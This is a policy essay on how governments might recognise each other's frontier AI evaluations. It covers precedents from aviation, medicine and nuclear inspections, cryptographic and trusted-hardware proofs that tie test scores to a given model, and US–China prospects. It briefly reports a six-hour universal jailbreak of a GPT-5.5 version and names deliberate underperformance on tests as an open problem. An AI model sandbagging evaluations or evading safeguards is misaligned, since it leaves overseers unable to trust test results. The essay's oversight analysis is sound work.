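Recognising another country's approvals is easier in aviation, where regulators have shared airworthiness standards for decades. Europe has Airbus and the United States has Boeing, so each side needs the other's approval and has a reason to treat the other's aircraft fairly. Britain has no frontier developer to give it similar bargaining power. Crashes are also obvious, whereas an attacker might use a model for months before anyone connected it with the damage.

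### Medicine inspections

The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the arrangement did not work in practice until November 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first had to assess each European country's inspectors. It recognised eight countries at first, and all 28 EU members by July 2019.

Under mutual recognition, the two regulators accept each other's findings on manufacturing practice, such as whether a factory keeps its equipment clean and its records accurate. Each regulator still decides which medicines to allow on its own market and can still inspect a factory itself.

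This narrower kind of recognition suits AI better than the approach used for aircraft. One government could accept another's finding that a developer protects its weights, keeps proper logs and runs the tests it has promised, and still judge for itself whether the model is too dangerous. Governments could also assess each other's institutes before an urgent case arises. Licensed auditors could supply some of the findings if their methods met a common standard.

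AI development differs from medicine manufacturing mainly in speed and stability. A factory may make the same medicine by the same process for years, while an AI developer can release several models in a single year. Manufacturing rules are also more settled than tests of AI agents. If governments took 19 years to make such an agreement work for AI, it would come much too late.

Software offers a quicker precedent. Since 1995 NIST has run a programme with Canada to validate cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and both governments rely on the certificates. Jake Taylor, who helped establish the American AI centre, cites the programme as a model in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). He wants the centre to publish a set of frontier tests alongside the classified ones, and points out that the algorithms protecting federal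 systems are public.

Public tests would make mutual recognition easier, but a test loses its value once developers know the questions, unlike a good cipher, which stays secure even when attackers know how it works. Institutes would therefore have to publish the method and some examples but keep the final questions secret.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material. Inspectors check these declarations against records, measurements, seals, cameras and samples. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot fine the state or seize its material.

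After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency had concentrated on material that states declared. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in states that accept it. A state can also end inspections, as North Korea did when it expelled inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month.

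Like nuclear inspectors, an AI inspectorate would have to check the models that developers declared and look for any that they did not. The large clusters of specialised chips used to train frontier models are physical objects, so inspectors can count them much as nuclear inspectors count fuel rods.

AI models are harder to track than plutonium because someone can copy a model in minutes without leaving a gap in any inventory. The IAEA also has an agreed figure, 8 kilograms, for the amount of plutonium that could make a bomb, but governments have not agreed on what level of hacking ability makes a model dangerous.

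The political difference is greater still. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections of states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only of facilities they choose to offer. Inspectors of AI would mainly need to enter the countries that already have the most powerful technology. An inspectorate that copied the nuclear arrangement would examine many countries without frontier developers and leave out the United States and China, where inspections matter most.

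### Proposals for an international system

The idea of an inspectorate gained political support in autumn 2026. On 21 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories want mandatory testing before deployment and evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

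The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the appeal at its launch. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) noted that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

Nine states, including Britain and France, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a more practical text on 9 November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). They agreed to work towards a common evaluation framework, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and build a public repository for material such as test protocols and results. This could raise the share of findings that other states learn about, but it would do less for the most dangerous findings, which are likely to count as sensitive. Developers promised to support independent evaluation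 only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which leaves their obligations roughly unchanged. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was due to co-host a summit on AI safety in Barbados. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) described the summit's aim as closing the gap between the risks and many countries' capacity to deal with them. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the September appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Her ministry said the main message was that AI should be human-centric and well governed and that countries should share its benefits more evenly, which falls far short of a right to inspect.

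American opposition is the largest obstacle. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation to a summit in Delhi in February 2026, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The American government has since agreed to talk to China about AI, but talks do not require either government to admit inspectors.

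Researchers have proposed more demanding systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) considers how to harmonise national testing so that governments could be sure nobody was carrying out unsafe or secret training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and halt dangerous advances, with verification to make up for the lack of trust. Their treaty would mainly govern what companies may build, and testing finished models would be a small part of it.

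Demis Hassabis has suggested an American standards body funded by the leading developers. Companies would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this arrangement would place the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Foreign governments would have a further reason to doubt the tests, since they would have no say in them.

Even a compulsory American test might be a poor basis for recognition by other governments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analysed a framework that would require the American centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, and a foreign government might then rely on an unfinished evaluation.

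### Proving which model was tested

Developers fear that inspectors will leak their weights, and inspectors fear that developers will show them the wrong model. Some technical methods could ease both fears.

Most verification arrangements begin with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights. If the developer changes a single weight, the fingerprint changes. Publishing the fingerprint commits the developer to one exact version without revealing the weights. The developer must then show that this version produced the test results.

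A zero-knowledge proof lets an outsider check mathematically that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applies the method to a version of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Each answer comes with a proof that it was produced by the weights the provider committed to.

Language models spend much of their effort multiplying large tables of numbers, so the proof has to confirm each multiplication cheaply. Suppose X has a rows and n columns, W is a table of weights with n rows and b columns, and the provider claims that their product is Y. The method picks a random number z and checks one equation:

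Σᵢ Σⱼ z^(ib+j) Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ z^(ib) Xᵢₖ) (Σⱼ z^j Wₖⱼ)

The two sides are equal for every z if Y is correct, but for at most a × b − 1 values of z if even one entry is wrong. The method draws z from a range so large that a false claim has almost no chance of passing. The work in the proof grows with a × n + n × b instead of a × n × b, so tables of 1,000 by 1,000 take about two million steps instead of a billion.

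To use the method, Wang had to convert the model's numbers into integers, so the proof applies to the converted version. If customers use the ordinary version, someone still has to show that the two behave alike before evaluators can rely on the proof.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to what an institute needs, because its proof links a claimed score to hidden weights. But the test text is part of the proof's public statement, so an institute could not keep its questions secret from the developer. Scoring fixed text is also much simpler than running a cyber test in which an agent takes thousands of actions on a network.

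Another difficulty is the amount of computation the proofs require. *NanoZK* (2026) reports measurements only for proofs of small pieces of a model, with layers up to 256 numbers wide. Its figures for a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, are projections. Together these results show that the mathematics works, but not that an institute could use it on a frontier model in the two weeks before release.

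Secure hardware is nearer to practical use. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read:

1. The hardware proves to both sides that it is running the agreed program.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted questions, so neither sees the other's secrets.
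3. The hardware runs the test and signs a record that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test.
4. When the developer later serves the model from similar hardware, users can check that their answer came from the version with that score.

The prototype used a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to fit. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an ordinary graphics processor. At the slower speed, one of AISI's 100-million-token cyber runs would take around 20 months. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer processors could reduce the overhead to about fivefold, but models too large for a single processor remain a problem.

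Everyone must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, which was Amazon in the prototype. That might satisfy Britain, but China and the United States would have little reason to trust each other's chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) suggest a data centre that both sides have inspected and where private calculations can run. They judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common goal. A joint testing laboratory would be one such agreement. They judge that rules about what happens inside data centres can't yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort.

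Proof that a declared model passed its test says nothing about a model the developer did not declare. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, therefore treat hidden computing as a separate problem. They propose six kinds of check:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that read the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure signals such as power use
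- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A power meter, for example, could reveal that a data centre was doing much more work than its owner had declared. The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, though loyal or frightened employees might say nothing. Many of the devices do not yet exist or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reaches a similar view and argues that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for missing technology. Governments willing to admit inspectors would not have to wait for that technology, but the two most important ones have so far shown no such willingness.

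None of these methods improves the test itself. A proof can show that the right model scored 20 per cent, but not that it performed as well as it could. Harack and colleagues list deliberate underperformance among the open problems.

### Matching the tested and released models

A test result is useful only if it applies to the product people use. Safety assessments of the 737 MAX fell behind as its design changed. AI developers change their products faster, often for good reasons, such as fixing a flaw that a test revealed.

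AISI's experts took six hours to get past an earlier version of GPT-5.5's safeguards with a universal jailbreak, one that worked across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked serious attempts. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test that final version. The public therefore had only OpenAI's account of the repair.

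If OpenAI had changed only the filters around the model, a fingerprint of the weights would not have revealed the change. The released product also includes standing instructions, tools and rules on who may use them, so a useful record would identify each of these parts as well as the weights. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, recommends records that reveal tampering and show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did.

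Aviation authorities classify design changes and examine the major ones more closely. Institutes could do the same for changes to AI models. New weights or powerful new tools would require another capability test, while a new filter would require only a repeat of the attacks that had defeated the old one. Institutes can already repeat those attacks on the public version, without pre-release access. They cannot do so when a developer gives a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

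### If China stays outside or joins

An arrangement without China could still cover many Chinese models, because their developers often publish the weights. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* describes this as a tendency "for now, at least". If Chinese companies began to keep their best models private, foreign institutes would lose their main way of testing them. As Chinese models become more capable, it will also be harder to hold American developers to a strict rule that their Chinese competitors avoid.

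China's participation would bring different problems. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that many Chinese ministries, security bodies and technical networks have a stake in AI, but that Beijing lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks. American officials would not know which Chinese body had the authority to sign off on a test result. The United States has a similar problem, with security agencies and CAISI sharing the work uneasily.

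The two governments also want different institutions. China's foreign ministry favours a central role for the UN, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while Kratsios rejected global governance altogether. Neither government is likely to give the other an unreleased model, because doing so might reveal trade secrets or provide a new weapon.

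More modest cooperation has begun. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing methods would not involve sharing models or results. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two sides to agree, at most, to notify each other of incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

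Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, set out three ways to build on this: oversight by people, mathematical proofs and checks on computing infrastructure. They say these methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Joint work on a small open-weight model would be a low-risk place to start, because neither side would have to reveal secrets and both could try to cheat the system before relying on it.

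The most likely arrangement in the next few years is parallel national testing, with some common methods and a channel for emergencies. Each government would test its own companies' models and tell the other that it had done so. That would be an improvement if it led China to test more thoroughly for hacking and biological risks, where its published rules set no pass mark. But neither government could check the other's claims about unreleased models.
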